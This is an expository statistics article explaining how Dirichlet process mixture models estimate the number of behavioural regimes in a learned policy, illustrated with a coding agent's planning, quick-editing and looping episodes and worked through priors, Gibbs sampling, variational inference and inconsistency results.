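# Estimating the number of behavioural regimes in a learned policy with Dirichlet process mixtures

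## Behavioural regimes and the problem of counting them

A policy is the rule that maps what an agent has observed to its next action. In a learned policy, the rule is usually a trained neural network, and nobody wrote down the behaviours that training produced. One policy may handle similar tasks in several recurring ways, each called a *behavioural regime* (many papers say "mode"). People who monitor or debug a policy have good reason to ask how many regimes it has, but they rarely know in advance. A Dirichlet process mixture is a natural candidate for estimating this number because it is a Bayesian clustering model that infers both the number of groups in a data set and their contents. How far to trust the inferred number depends partly on what it counts, which is not obvious.

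### A coding agent as the example

Suppose a coding agent, which is a language model plus software that lets it read files, edit them and run tests, has the task of fixing a bug. One complete run on one bug is an *episode*, and each action, with the response it gets, is a *step*. In 600 of 1,000 episodes, the agent plans first, reading the relevant code before it changes anything. In 380, it starts editing immediately. In the remaining 20, it loops, repeatedly making an edit, running the same test and getting the same failure.

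Real coding agents show these habits, although the counts are invented. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 episodes from 19 coding agents on 500 bugs. On one bug, two agents each used 32 steps. One browsed the code, tried several patches that failed, and eventually reached a passing test. The other patched at step 1 and then alternated between patches and runtime errors until the end. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which agents build whole code repositories, describes an edit-test loop, a navigation loop with much reading and no editing, and "blind editing", in which the agent makes repeated edits without testing between them.

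Most of these are contrasts between agents, but the question here is about one policy. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that each agent's style barely changed with the size of the fix. One agent made its first edit at step 0 on every task, while another waited until about step 9.5. An analyst who pools the logs of 19 agents and finds several clusters may have counted agents rather than behavioural regimes. The data also include only one run per agent per task, so they can't show how much an agent's behaviour varies across repeated attempts at the same bug.

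*Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* (2024) clustered the episodes of a single trained policy that drives a car to a goal. Near the boundary where the car has just enough energy to reach the goal directly, the policy switched between regimes inconsistently. The paper hypothesised that the policy had learned something wrong about the environment there, and tested this by altering the policy in that region.

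To cluster episodes, the analyst first turns each one into a *feature vector*, a fixed list of numerical measurements. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, use eight. Four measure how much of the agent's activity goes to exploring, reading files, writing to non-test files and running tests. The other four measure how varied the actions are, how often the agent switches tools, whether it inspects its changes after writing, and whether it stops without verifying them. They compute these measurements for a whole agent, but an analyst could compute much the same ones for a single episode.

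The choice of features limits what any later method can find. Badertdinov and Golubev also count consecutive repeated failures, which are adjacent failed attempts with the same operations, command and file paths. This count comes close to defining the looping regime, but it isn't among the eight numbers in the profile, so a loop would show up there only indirectly. The measurements also contain errors, since the rule-based parser matched the consensus of six language models on only 82.4% of basic action types. Other studies use yes/no features, such as whether exploration comes before the first edit, which is one of seven patterns in *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026). A model built for continuous measurements would fit such features poorly.

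### The finite mixture model

The standard model for data of this kind is a finite mixture:

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, f(x \mid \theta_k)$$

Here $x$ is the feature vector of one episode and $K$ is the number of components. The weights $\pi_k$ are positive and sum to 1. The kernel $f$ is the family of distributions that the analyst assumes for each component (often the normal), and $\theta_k$ holds the parameters of component $k$, such as its mean and covariance. The model generates an episode by selecting component $k$ with probability $\pi_k$ and then drawing $x$ from $f(x \mid \theta_k)$. In the example, $K = 3$ and the weights are 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. The usual version treats episodes as independent draws, so their order carries no information. This assumption is often false for behaviour logs.

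Fitting reverses this process by starting from the episodes and inferring the components. We don't observe which component produced an episode $x$, but given the parameters, the probability that it was component $k$ is $\pi_k f(x \mid \theta_k)$ divided by the sum of this expression over all components. Assigning each episode to a component produces clusters.

A component is part of the model whether or not it generated any of the data, while a cluster is a group of observations, so there can never be more clusters than observations. Grün and Malsiner-Walli (2022), in *Bayesian Finite Mixture Models*, write $K$ for the number of components and $K_+$ for the number of clusters, and compare them to the number of species in a population and in a sample. If the coding agent loops in 2% of episodes, a log of 50 episodes has a $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%, chance of containing no loops, in which case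 $K$ is 3 but $K_+$ is at most 2.

The density $p(x)$ also does not uniquely determine $K$, because adding a component with weight zero, or duplicating a component and splitting its weight between the copies, leaves $p(x)$ unchanged. The true $K$ is therefore usually defined as the smallest number of components that gives $p(x)$, but Celeux, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Robert (2018), in *Model Selection for Mixture Models*, still call it "a poorly defined quantity". A Dirichlet process mixture has infinitely many components, so the analyst estimates the number of clusters instead. Software may truncate the infinite list of components at a finite length, but *Exact two-stage finite-mixture representations for species sampling processes* (2025) warns against interpreting this kind of truncation as a true number of clusters, because it is a computational device.

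### Three numbers with one name

"The number of regimes" can mean at least three things:

- the regimes the policy is *capable of*
- the regimes it actually *visited* in a given set of logs
- the clusters an analyst *reports*

A safety team probably cares most about how many regimes the policy is capable of, which is the number that data constrain least. It isn't defined until someone specifies which tasks count. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often language models produce extremely long or repetitive output, and the estimates varied substantially with both the distribution of prompts and the model. Likewise, a coding agent that is only asked for one-line fixes might never loop.

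Once the tasks are fixed, the obstacle to counting regimes is that some are rare. A regime that occurs in one episode in 1,000 has about a 61% chance of being absent from 500 episodes, and it takes roughly 3,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Ecologists face the same problem when counting species. Mao and Lindsay (2007) proved in *Estimating the number of classes* that confidence intervals for the number of classes are necessarily one-sided. Data can support a lower bound, but a valid upper limit is often infinite because the population could always contain many more classes, each too rare to have appeared in the sample.

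The lower bound can still be useful. A simple estimate of it adds $n_1^2 / (2 n_2)$ to the number of classes seen, where $n_1$ is the number of classes seen exactly once and $n_2$ the number seen exactly twice. In a village cholera epidemic, 55 households had recorded cases, 32 of them with one case and 16 with two, so the formula gives $55 + 32^2 / (2 \times 16) = 87$ affected households. The household of each cholera case was known, but a policy's episodes have no regime labels, so the analyst has to infer the regimes before estimating how many are missing.

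Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, reached a similar conclusion about the number of peaks in an unknown distribution. For example, one can state with 95% confidence that there are at least three peaks, but generally not that there are between three and five.

Forecasting can partly address this problem for behaviours that someone can name. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test query elicits a given behaviour, then extrapolated the largest of these probabilities to bigger deployments. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. The method needs a definition of the behaviour in advance, so it can't count regimes that nobody has thought of.

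Data bear most directly on the number of regimes the policy visited. Once a regime is defined, this number is a fact about a finite log, but the analyst has to infer it using a choice of features and kernel. The reported number requires no inference, since anyone with the same logs and code can reproduce it. Reproducing it shows that the procedure is stable, but the procedure may still be wrong about the policy.

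### What goes wrong with a fixed number

Many clustering methods require the analyst to choose $K$ before starting. If the analyst of the coding agent chooses 2, the 20 looping episodes probably join the 380 quick-editing episodes, because both involve little reading and a lot of writing. If a quick-editing episode averages 0.5 repeated failures and a looping one averages 12, the merged cluster averages about 1.1. The analyst couldn't tell from that average that one episode in 20 in the cluster is stuck.

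Suppose the analyst chooses 6 components, which is more than the number of regimes. The model has to fit the extra components to some of the data, and it may split the planning regime into long plans and short plans because that regime is the largest. Someone reading the results could take these for separate strategies, and might even try to train one of them away.

A bad $K$ may not give a visibly bad fit. Celeux and colleagues show this with measurements of enzyme activity. They fitted three normal components, then four under each of two priors on the weights. Under one prior, a component of weight 0.61 split into two, with weights 0.38 and 0.23. Under the other, the fourth component had a weight of only 0.012 and captured the largest observations. The three fitted curves are close to one another, and two are nearly identical. An extra component can therefore be a needless split or a possible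 rare group, and the overall fit hardly distinguishes the two.

### Choosing the number by a score

The common way round is to fit the model for several values of $K$ and keep the one with the best score. The most popular score for mixtures is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

$$\mathrm{BIC}(K) = -2 \log L_K + \nu_K \log n$$

$L_K$ is the maximised likelihood, $\nu_K$ the number of free parameters and $n$ the number of observations. In this form, a lower score is better. With eight features and unrestricted normal components, each extra component adds 45 parameters, which raises the score by about 311 at 1,000 episodes. With the fit to the other 980 episodes unchanged, a component for the 20 loops lowers the score only if it raises the probability density of each loop more than 2,000-fold on average. Only a very distinct regime can produce an increase that large.

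BIC can also overestimate the number of components. Celeux and colleagues report that on real data it has a marked tendency to select many components, sometimes the largest number tested, because real groups seldom match the kernel's shape exactly. For eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, three components give the best BIC by a small margin. A related criterion that penalises overlapping clusters selects two, and the third component seems to model non-normality within one of two obvious groups.

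The silhouette score needs no probability model. For each observation, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is $(b - a)/\max(a, b)$, averaged over all observations, and higher is better. It is undefined for a single cluster, so choosing the number of clusters by this score can never lead to the conclusion that a policy has one regime. If 20 of 1,000 episodes are loops, they have only 2% of the weight in the average.

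Either way, the analyst ends up with one number and usually discards how close the runners-up were. Casa and Ferrari (2025), in *Confidence set for mixture order selection*, measured how much this can matter using data simulated from four normal mixtures. For two of them, each with three overlapping components, BIC found the right number in only about 2% to 3% of samples of size 100 and about a third of samples of size 1,000. Their alternative keeps every $K$ that a test can't distinguish from the selected one. At 1,000 observations, the 95% version contained the true number at least 97% of the time for those two mixtures, but it listed about four values on average. On a well-known set of 82 galaxy velocities, BIC chose 4 and the confidence set was {4, 5, 6}. Their method handles only a single measured variable, so it can't be applied directly to an eight-number feature vector, but reporting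 only one $K$ presumably hides uncertainty there too.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theorems describe what happens as data accumulate, under stated assumptions, and are most useful here for ruling things out. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) gives the example of fitting a mixture of at most ten normal components to data from one Laplace distribution, which has a single sharp peak. The posterior should settle on exactly ten components, and more data will not fix this. The theorem does not establish how large the error is at 1,000 episodes.

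Simulations fill that gap, since whoever writes the simulator knows the true number of regimes and can count a method's errors at any sample size. The results hold for the kinds of data the simulator produces. If real regimes are skewed, a method's success on normal clusters is weak evidence that it will count them correctly.

Applied studies can sometimes check clusters against outside labels. Grün and Malsiner-Walli clustered three blood measurements from 145 adults whom clinicians had sorted into three diabetes groups. A model that allowed up to ten components produced three clusters. But when they fixed the number at three and got clusters of the same sizes, 14% of the patients were in the wrong group, so a model can have the right number of clusters and still misclassify patients. Policies rarely come with such labels. Intervening on the policy, as in the car study, is probably the nearest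 substitute.

Logs of deployed agents show what happened on particular tasks with a particular version of the agent. If the runs are repeated, the logs also provide a baseline for noise. Badertdinov and Golubev split the runs of identical agents into halves and found that the halves differed on three or more of six workflow measures in 0.78% of comparisons, against 96.7% for pairs of different agents with nearly equal success rates. This is good evidence that the agents work differently, but it does not show whether the runs of any one agent fall into separate groups, since two agents that each have a single broad regime could produce the same result.

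## How a Dirichlet process mixture infers a number of clusters

In a Dirichlet process mixture, the number of clusters has a prior distribution, which Bayes' rule updates to a posterior using the data. The prior matters because it usually still has some influence on the posterior.

### The model

Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, write the model in three lines:

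$$G \sim \mathrm{DP}(\alpha, H), \qquad \theta_i \mid G \sim G, \qquad x_i \mid \theta_i \sim F(\theta_i)$$

In a Dirichlet process mixture, the feature vector $x_i$ of episode $i$ is drawn from the kernel $F$ with parameters $\theta_i$. Each $\theta_i$ is drawn from $G$, an unknown distribution over parameter values. Because $G$ is unknown, the model places a Dirichlet process prior on it, with concentration parameter $\alpha$ and base measure $H$.

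Nothing here mentions clusters. They come from a property of $G$ that Ferguson (1973), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Some Nonparametric Problems*, proved when he introduced the Dirichlet process. His definition starts by dividing the space of parameter values into any finite number of regions $B_1, \dots, B_m$. The probabilities that $G$ gives to these regions must then satisfy

$$(G(B_1), \dots, G(B_m)) \sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}(\alpha H(B_1), \dots, \alpha H(B_m))$$

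where the Dirichlet distribution is a standard distribution over proportions that sum to 1. On average, $G$ gives each region the same probability as $H$ does, and a larger $\alpha$ keeps $G$ closer to $H$. But even if $H$ is smooth, like a normal distribution, $G$ is discrete with probability one. It puts all its probability on a list of separate values, so two draws from $G$ can be exactly equal.

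Ferguson counted this as a disadvantage. Suppose a statistician tests whether data are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, with a Dirichlet process as the prior for the alternative. The only non-trivial Bayes rule is to reject uniformity if two observations are exactly equal, which is not the test the statistician intended.

Antoniak (1974), in *Mixtures of Dirichlet Processes with Applications to Bayesian Nonparametric Problems*, studied the case where we observe draws from a Dirichlet process only through random error, as in the third line of the model. The feature vectors can then all differ even when some of the hidden $\theta_i$ are equal. Episodes with the same $\theta_i$ came from the same component and form a cluster, so the number of clusters, $K_n$, is the number of distinct values among $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$.

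### The Chinese restaurant process

Ferguson's main theorem determines how often values repeat. After one draw $\theta_1$, the posterior for $G$ is another Dirichlet process, whose measure is $\alpha H$ plus a mass of 1 at $\theta_1$. Since $\alpha H$ has total mass $\alpha$, the next draw equals $\theta_1$ with probability $1/(\alpha + 1)$. With $\alpha = 1$, any two episodes have a 50% prior chance of sharing a component.

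The same argument works for every later draw. If the first $i - 1$ episodes form clusters of sizes $n_1, n_2, \dots$, then

$$P(\text{episode } i \text{ joins cluster } k) = \frac{n_k}{i - 1 + \alpha}, \qquad P(\text{episode } i \text{ opens a new cluster}) = \frac{\alpha}{i - 1 + \alpha}$$

This is the Chinese restaurant process, named for an imagined restaurant with infinitely many tables, where customers tend to sit where many others already sit. A new customer chooses an empty table as if $\alpha$ people were already sitting there. The coding agent has 600 planning episodes, 380 quick-editing episodes and 20 loops. With $\alpha = 1$, and before we look at its features, episode 1,001 belongs to these clusters with probabilities 600/1001, 380/1001 and 20/1001, and to a new cluster with probability 1/1001.

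The rule describes episodes arriving one by one, but the order turns out not to matter. Multiplying the probabilities along a sequence of $n$ episodes gives the probability of a whole partition $A$ into $s$ clusters of sizes $a_1, \dots, a_s$, which Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, write as

$$P(A) = \frac{\alpha^s}{\alpha(\alpha+1)\cdots(\alpha+n-1)} \prod_{j=1}^{s} (a_j - 1)!$$

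For a fixed $\alpha$, the probability of a partition depends only on the sizes of its clusters, so the order of the episodes doesn't matter. This property is called exchangeability. For example, with four episodes and $\alpha = 1$, the partition that puts one particular episode alone and the other three together has probability 1/12, whether the lone episode came first or last.

There is also a route to the same rule from the finite mixture. Neal (2000), in *Markov Chain Sampling Methods for Dirichlet Process Mixture Models*, starts with $K$ components whose weights have a symmetric Dirichlet prior with parameter $\alpha/K$. Episode $i$ then belongs to component $k$ with probability

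$$\frac{n_k + \alpha/K}{i - 1 + \alpha}$$

As the number of components $K$ grows, the $\alpha/K$ added to each component's count becomes negligible. But the number of empty components also grows, and their combined probability approaches $\alpha/(i - 1 + \alpha)$, the probability that observation $i$ starts a new cluster. A Dirichlet process mixture is therefore the limit of ordinary finite mixtures as $K \to \infty$.

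Neal finds the infinite version attractive partly because it "bypasses the need to determine the 'correct' number of components". Someone who only wants a good estimate of the density $p(x)$ can therefore ignore $K_n$. Someone counting regimes can't ignore it, because they are using the model to determine how many there are.

### Stick-breaking

The Chinese restaurant process never constructs $G$. Blei and Jordan (2006), in *Variational Inference for Dirichlet Process Mixtures*, credit Sethuraman (1994) with a construction that does:

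$$v_k \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1, \alpha), \qquad w_k = v_k \prod_{j=1}^{k-1} (1 - v_j), \qquad \theta^*_k \sim H, \qquad G = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} w_k \, \delta_{\theta^*_k}$$

The mixture weights come from repeatedly breaking a stick of length 1. A random fraction $v_1$ of the stick gives the first component's weight $w_1$, a random fraction $v_2$ of what remains gives $w_2$, and so on forever. Each component also has parameters $\theta^*_k$, drawn independently from $H$, and $\delta_{\theta^*_k}$ denotes a point mass at $\theta^*_k$. The fractions average $1/(1 + \alpha)$, so with $\alpha = 1$ the expected weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. This pattern is an assumption about the relative frequencies of regimes, and a policy may not satisfy it.

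The two descriptions agree, and one case is simple enough to check by hand. Let $S$ be the probability that two episodes share a component. Both fall in the first piece with probability $E[v_1^2] = 2/((1+\alpha)(2+\alpha))$. Both fall in the remainder with probability $E[(1-v_1)^2] = \alpha/(2+\alpha)$, and the remainder is just a smaller copy of the whole stick, so

$$S = \frac{2}{(1+\alpha)(2+\alpha)} + \frac{\alpha}{2+\alpha}\, S$$

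The solution is $S = 1/(1+\alpha)$, the same as in the restaurant. More generally, as the log grows, the proportion of episodes in the first cluster to appear settles at a random value with a $\mathrm{Beta}(1, \alpha)$ distribution. The lengths of the stick's pieces are the long-run proportions of episodes at the restaurant's tables.

Stick-breaking also shows that the number of components is always infinite. To get the coding agent's weights of 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02, the first break must take 0.6 of the stick and the second 0.95 of the remaining 0.4. The third would then have to take all of the remaining 0.02, which has probability zero. The prior can closely approximate a policy with three regimes by giving the fourth and later components tiny weights, but it assigns no probability to exactly three.

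### What the prior implies about the count

Episode $i$ opens a new cluster with probability $\alpha/(\alpha + i - 1)$, whatever happened before. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of clusters before the analyst has seen any features:

$$E[K_n] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + i - 1} \approx \alpha \log\left(1 + \frac{n}{\alpha}\right)$$

So the expected count grows roughly like $\alpha \log n$.

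| Observations | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 15.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 7.5 | 27.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 9.8 | 38.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.4 | 14.4 | 61.5 |

Antoniak also gives the full distribution:

$$P(K_n = k) = \frac{|s(n,k)|\, \alpha^k}{\alpha(\alpha+1)\cdots(\alpha+n-1)}$$

where $|s(n,k)|$ is an unsigned Stirling number of the first kind, a standard quantity in combinatorics. Escobar and West (1995), in *Bayesian Density Estimation and Inference Using Mixtures*, tabulate it for $\alpha = 1$. At 100 observations the most probable count is 5, with probability 0.21, and the counts from 4 to 6 have 0.58 between them. At 500 observations the most probable counts are 6 and 7. For large logs, Ascolani (2026), in *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures*, summarises the behaviour as concentration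 around $\alpha \log n$.

Under the prior, the expected number of clusters grows with the length of the behaviour log, even if the policy stays the same. Each tenfold increase in length adds about $2.3\alpha$ expected clusters. Suppose a team fits the model with $\alpha = 1$ to 1,000 episodes, later fits it to 10,000, and finds two more clusters. The prior expectation has risen by about 2.3, so the two extra clusters are weak evidence that the policy does anything new.

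The choice of unit has the same effect. If each of 1,000 episodes has 30 steps, clustering steps instead of episodes gives 30,000 observations and raises the expected number of clusters at $\alpha = 1$ from 7.5 to 10.9.

With $\alpha = 1$, the prior also gives a surprisingly low probability, exactly $1/n$, to all $n$ observations belonging to one cluster. An analyst who thinks a policy quite likely has a single regime but uses $\alpha = 1$ on 1,000 episodes has given that possibility a prior probability of 0.1%. With $\alpha = 0.1$ it would be about 48%.

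The model can still be used for counting. Escobar and West treat it as a reasonable stand-in for a finite mixture with an unknown number of components if $\alpha$ is fairly small and the implied prior on the count, at the actual sample size, acceptably represents what the analyst believes. The second condition is easy to check from the formula above, and I see no good reason to skip it.

### How the features change the count

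Once the features are in, the posterior probability of a partition is proportional to

$$\alpha^s \prod_{j=1}^{s} (a_j - 1)! \; m(x_{A_j}), \qquad m(x_{A_j}) = \int \prod_{i \in A_j} f(x_i \mid \theta)\, H(d\theta)$$

The marginal likelihood $m$ measures how well a single component fits all the episodes in a cluster, averaged over parameter values drawn from $H$. An extra cluster makes a partition more probable only if the gain in $m$ outweighs the change in the other factors.

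The coding agent's 20 looping episodes could form their own cluster or join the 380 quick-editing episodes. The prior probability of the split, relative to the merged cluster of 400, is $\alpha \cdot 379! \cdot 19! / 399!$, or about $e^{-80}$ at $\alpha = 1$. The features therefore have to favour the split by a factor of $e^{80}$ to make the two partitions equally probable. That is a factor of about 54 per looping episode, which the features of a distinct regime can easily provide.

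Raising $\alpha$ to 10 has little effect here, lowering the required advantage only from 54-fold to 49-fold. But separating a single odd episode from 380 others requires a 380-fold advantage at $\alpha = 1$ and only a 38-fold advantage at $\alpha = 10$. So $\alpha$ affects the smallest clusters most, and a cluster of one episode adds as much to $K_n$ as a cluster of 600.

### One Gibbs update

Ten episodes already have 115,975 possible partitions, so nobody computes the posterior by listing them. The usual alternative is to draw a sample of partitions from it. Neal describes several ways to do this with Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws one unknown while holding the others fixed. In the collapsed version, integration removes $G$ and the component parameters, and only the cluster labels remain. One update works like this:

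1. Take one episode out of its cluster, and delete the cluster if it is now empty.
2. For each remaining cluster, multiply its size by the predictive density of the episode's features, given the cluster's other members.
3. For a new cluster, multiply $\alpha$ by the density of the features averaged over the base measure.
4. Rescale these numbers to sum to 1, and draw the episode's new label with those probabilities.

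A sweep applies these steps to every episode. Step 2 uses the Chinese restaurant rule as if the episode had arrived last, which is valid only because the model is exchangeable. The densities have simple formulas if $H$ is conjugate to the kernel, meaning that the posterior for a component's parameters belongs to the same family as $H$. Neal gives other algorithms for when $H$ is not conjugate.

This example updates the cluster assignment of an episode with one feature, whose value is 0.1. The kernel is $N(\theta, 1)$, the base measure is $N(0, 9)$ and $\alpha = 1$. Cluster A contains −2.1, −2.0 and −1.9, and cluster B contains 2.0 and 2.2.

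For cluster A, the posterior precision of $\theta$ (the inverse of its variance) is $3 + 1/9 = 3.11$. The posterior mean is therefore $-6/3.11 = -1.93$ and the variance is 0.32. Adding the kernel's variance of 1 gives the predictive distribution $N(-1.93, 1.32)$. The same calculation applies to cluster B. For a new cluster, the predictive variance is 10, the sum of the variances of the base measure and the kernel.

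| Option | Size or $\alpha$ | Predictive distribution | Density at 0.1 | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 3 | $N(-1.93, 1.32)$ | 0.073 | 0.219 | 0.41 |
| Cluster B | 2 | $N(1.99, 1.47)$ | 0.098 | 0.196 | 0.36 |
| New cluster | 1 | $N(0, 10)$ | 0.126 | 0.126 | 0.23 |

The new cluster has the highest density but the lowest probability, because the probabilities also depend on cluster size. The sampler draws a cluster at random using these probabilities rather than choosing the most probable one, so in about a quarter of such updates the episode gets its own cluster and the count rises from 2 to 3.

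Widening the base measure to $N(0, 100)$ lowers the probability of a new cluster from 0.23 to about 0.10. An analyst might make this change to express ignorance about where components lie, without expecting it to affect the clustering. The wider base measure spreads its probability over values far from the data, so its density at 0.1 drops from 0.126 to 0.040. With eight independent features, each with its base measure widened in the same way, the density at a similar point near the centre would fall by a factor of about 10,000.

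The base measure $H$ mainly affects ambiguous episodes. For an episode at 6, far from both clusters, the probability of a new cluster is about 0.88 with the narrower base measure and 0.89 with the wider one. A vague base measure can suppress clusters, just as a large $\alpha$ can create them, so reporting $\alpha$ without $H$ gives only part of the prior.

### Reading the number off the samples

After enough sweeps, the partitions behave like draws from the posterior. To estimate the posterior distribution of $K_n$, the analyst counts the clusters in each saved partition and makes a histogram. If 2,600 of 10,000 saved partitions contain seven clusters, the estimated probability of seven clusters is 0.26.

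Escobar and West sampled partitions of the 82 galaxy velocities for which BIC chose four components. They discarded the first 2,000 sweeps, then saved every 150th until they had 10,000 partitions. With $\alpha = 1$, the most probable number of clusters was seven, with probability 0.26, and the probability of five to nine clusters was 0.90. Under the prior, the most probable numbers were four and five.

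Increasing $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1 to 2 moved the posterior markedly towards larger counts but made no detectable difference to the estimated densities. The 82 observations were enough to estimate the shape of the distribution reasonably well, but the number of components still depended on the prior, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants the count.

Escobar and West also counted the peaks in each sampled density. Five was the most probable number, with probability 0.49. They regard the number of peaks as a conservative lower bound on the number of components, because two overlapping components can share a peak. They also regard it as less dependent on the normal kernel, because a single skewed group of galaxies may need two or more normal components.

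The histogram's accuracy depends on how well the sampler explores the possible partitions. Collapsed Gibbs sampling moves one episode at a time, so if the looping episodes start inside the quick-editing cluster, one of them has to move to a cluster of its own before the others can join it. That intermediate partition may be much less probable than either the starting partition or the final one, and a short run may never get past it. Runs from different starting partitions can reveal this problem if they produce different histograms.

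Relabelling the clusters doesn't change their number, so it doesn't affect the histogram, but it does complicate identifying the clusters themselves. Chaumeny and colleagues point out that the labels 1, 1, 2 and 2, 2, 1 describe the same partition of three observations, so averaging labels over samples is meaningless. Analysts usually choose one representative partition by minimising a loss function, and its number of clusters can differ from the peak of the histogram.

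### A prior on α

Since the count is sensitive to $\alpha$, most analysts don't fix it but give it a prior as well. Escobar and West use a gamma distribution, with shape $a$ and rate $b$. Given the number of clusters $k$ in the current partition, the posterior for $\alpha$ is

$$p(\alpha \mid k) \propto p(\alpha)\, \alpha^k \, \frac{\Gamma(\alpha)}{\Gamma(\alpha + n)}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. The sizes of the clusters and the features don't appear. They affect $\alpha$ only through $k$.

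Sampling from this distribution adds two steps to every sweep. The first step draws an auxiliary number $\eta$ from $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha + 1, n)$. The second draws the new $\alpha$ from a gamma distribution with rate $b - \log \eta$ and shape either $a + k$ or $a + k - 1$. The odds of the first shape against the second are $(a + k - 1)$ to $n(b - \log \eta)$.

For the galaxy data, Escobar and West chose a gamma prior on $\alpha$ with shape 2 and rate 4, whose mean is 0.5. The posterior on the number of components became somewhat wider. Six and seven components became equally probable, at 0.21 each, and the probability of five to nine components fell from 0.90 to 0.83. This posterior seems to reflect the uncertainty better because it accounts for not knowing $\alpha$. It still depends on the gamma prior, and they note that small data sets typically contain very little information about $\alpha$.

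A partition with many clusters leads to larger draws of $\alpha$, which make new clusters more probable in the next sweep. A high estimate of $\alpha$ is therefore not separate evidence that a policy has many regimes. Even so, Ascolani and colleagues show that in some settings, the choice between a fixed $\alpha$ and a prior on $\alpha$ determines whether the estimated number of clusters converges to the true number as the data accumulate.

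### Variational inference

Gibbs sampling can be slow on large logs. Blei and Jordan replace it with an optimisation problem. They choose a simpler family of distributions $q$ over the unknowns $W$ (the stick fractions, the component parameters and the labels) and look for the member closest to the posterior. In practice, this means maximising the right-hand side of

$$\log p(x) \ge E_q[\log p(W, x)] - E_q[\log q(W)]$$

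The two sides differ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to the posterior, which measures how far apart the two distributions are, so raising the bound brings $q$ closer to the posterior.

Two simplifications make this feasible. First, the unknowns are independent under $q$, although they are dependent in the true posterior. Second, $q$ sets the fraction $v_T$ to 1, so the $T$-th piece takes the rest of the stick and $q$ uses only the first $T$ components. The model itself still has infinitely many components, so $T$ affects only the quality of the approximation.

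The algorithm then alternates between updates until the bound stops improving. Let $\phi_{i,t}$ be the probability under $q$ that episode $i$ belongs to component $t$. The distribution of the stick fraction $v_t$ is a beta distribution with parameters

$$1 + \sum_i \phi_{i,t} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \alpha + \sum_i \sum_{j > t} \phi_{i,j}$$

These are 1 plus the expected number of episodes in component $t$, and $\alpha$ plus the expected number in all later components. The algorithm updates the component parameters similarly, then recomputes each $\phi_{i,t}$ from the new weights and parameters. Unused components stay almost empty. In one example with 100 simulated points and $T = 20$, the fitted approximation used five components.

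Variational inference was much faster than Gibbs sampling when Blei and Jordan analysed 5,000 news photographs, each with 192 measurements. With $T = 150$, it took about four hours and used 79 components. Gibbs sampling would have completed only 16 sweeps in that time. Variational inference was also faster on simulated data with 5 to 50 dimensions, and the two methods assigned similar probabilities to new observations.

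That comparison is good evidence about prediction but weak evidence about the number of clusters, because an approximation can predict well with one cluster too many or too few. The method can also stop at a local maximum, so Blei and Jordan run it several times and keep the result with the best bound. Gibbs sampling gives a histogram of $K_n$, but variational inference usually gives a list of components with the expected number of episodes in each. To get a number of clusters from this list, the analyst has to choose a minimum size for a component to be counted.

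A different shortcut is to truncate the model, breaking the stick into finitely many pieces instead of infinitely many. Ascolani proved that, when the data come from a finite mixture and the model uses the right kernel, a truncation with at least as many components as the true mixture estimates the density at the same rate as the full model. But to reproduce the full model's clustering, the truncation needs a number of components that grows like $\log n$. A truncation with enough components to estimate the density well can therefore still have too few to reproduce the number of clusters that the full Dirichlet process would infer.

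## What theorems say about the inferred number

A truncated Dirichlet process mixture can estimate the density well and still miscount the clusters. The full model can too, even with unlimited data and the right kernel. Suppose the episodes are independent draws from a finite mixture with exactly $t$ components, all from the family the analyst assumes. A model is *consistent for the number of clusters* if the posterior probability that $K_n = t$ tends to 1 as $n$ grows. Estimating the density well doesn't guarantee this, because a few extra components of tiny weight barely change the density.

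### Why extra clusters survive

Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, analysed a very simple case. The data come from a single standard normal distribution, the kernel is $N(\theta, 1)$, the base measure is $N(0, 1)$ and $\alpha = 1$. The correct number of clusters is one, but they proved that the posterior probability of one cluster tends to 0 as the sample size grows.

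This happens because any of the $n$ observations can be the one on its own. With $\alpha = 1$, the partition with one cluster has prior probability $1/n$. A partition that isolates one particular observation has a much smaller prior probability, $1/(n(n-1))$, but the $n$ such partitions together have probability $1/(n-1)$, slightly more than the single cluster has. More data therefore doesn't make a stray singleton less probable relative to the correct partition.

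The likelihood doesn't help much either. Isolating one observation multiplies the marginal likelihood by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1}{2n}}\; e^{-\bar{x}^2/2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the sample mean. As $\bar{x}$ approaches 0, this factor approaches 0.71. The posterior odds of two clusters against one therefore stay above about 0.7, which limits the probability of one cluster to about 0.59 in large samples. (Miller and Harrison count only half of these partitions, so their limit is 0.74.)

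The rest of the proof considers small clusters of other sizes. The partitions that separate some group of $k$ observations from the rest have, in total, about $1/k$ times the prior probability of the single cluster, and on average the likelihood doesn't rule them out. The sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ has no upper limit, so the posterior probability of one cluster goes to 0. But the sum grows only logarithmically, so the proof guarantees only a very slow decline.

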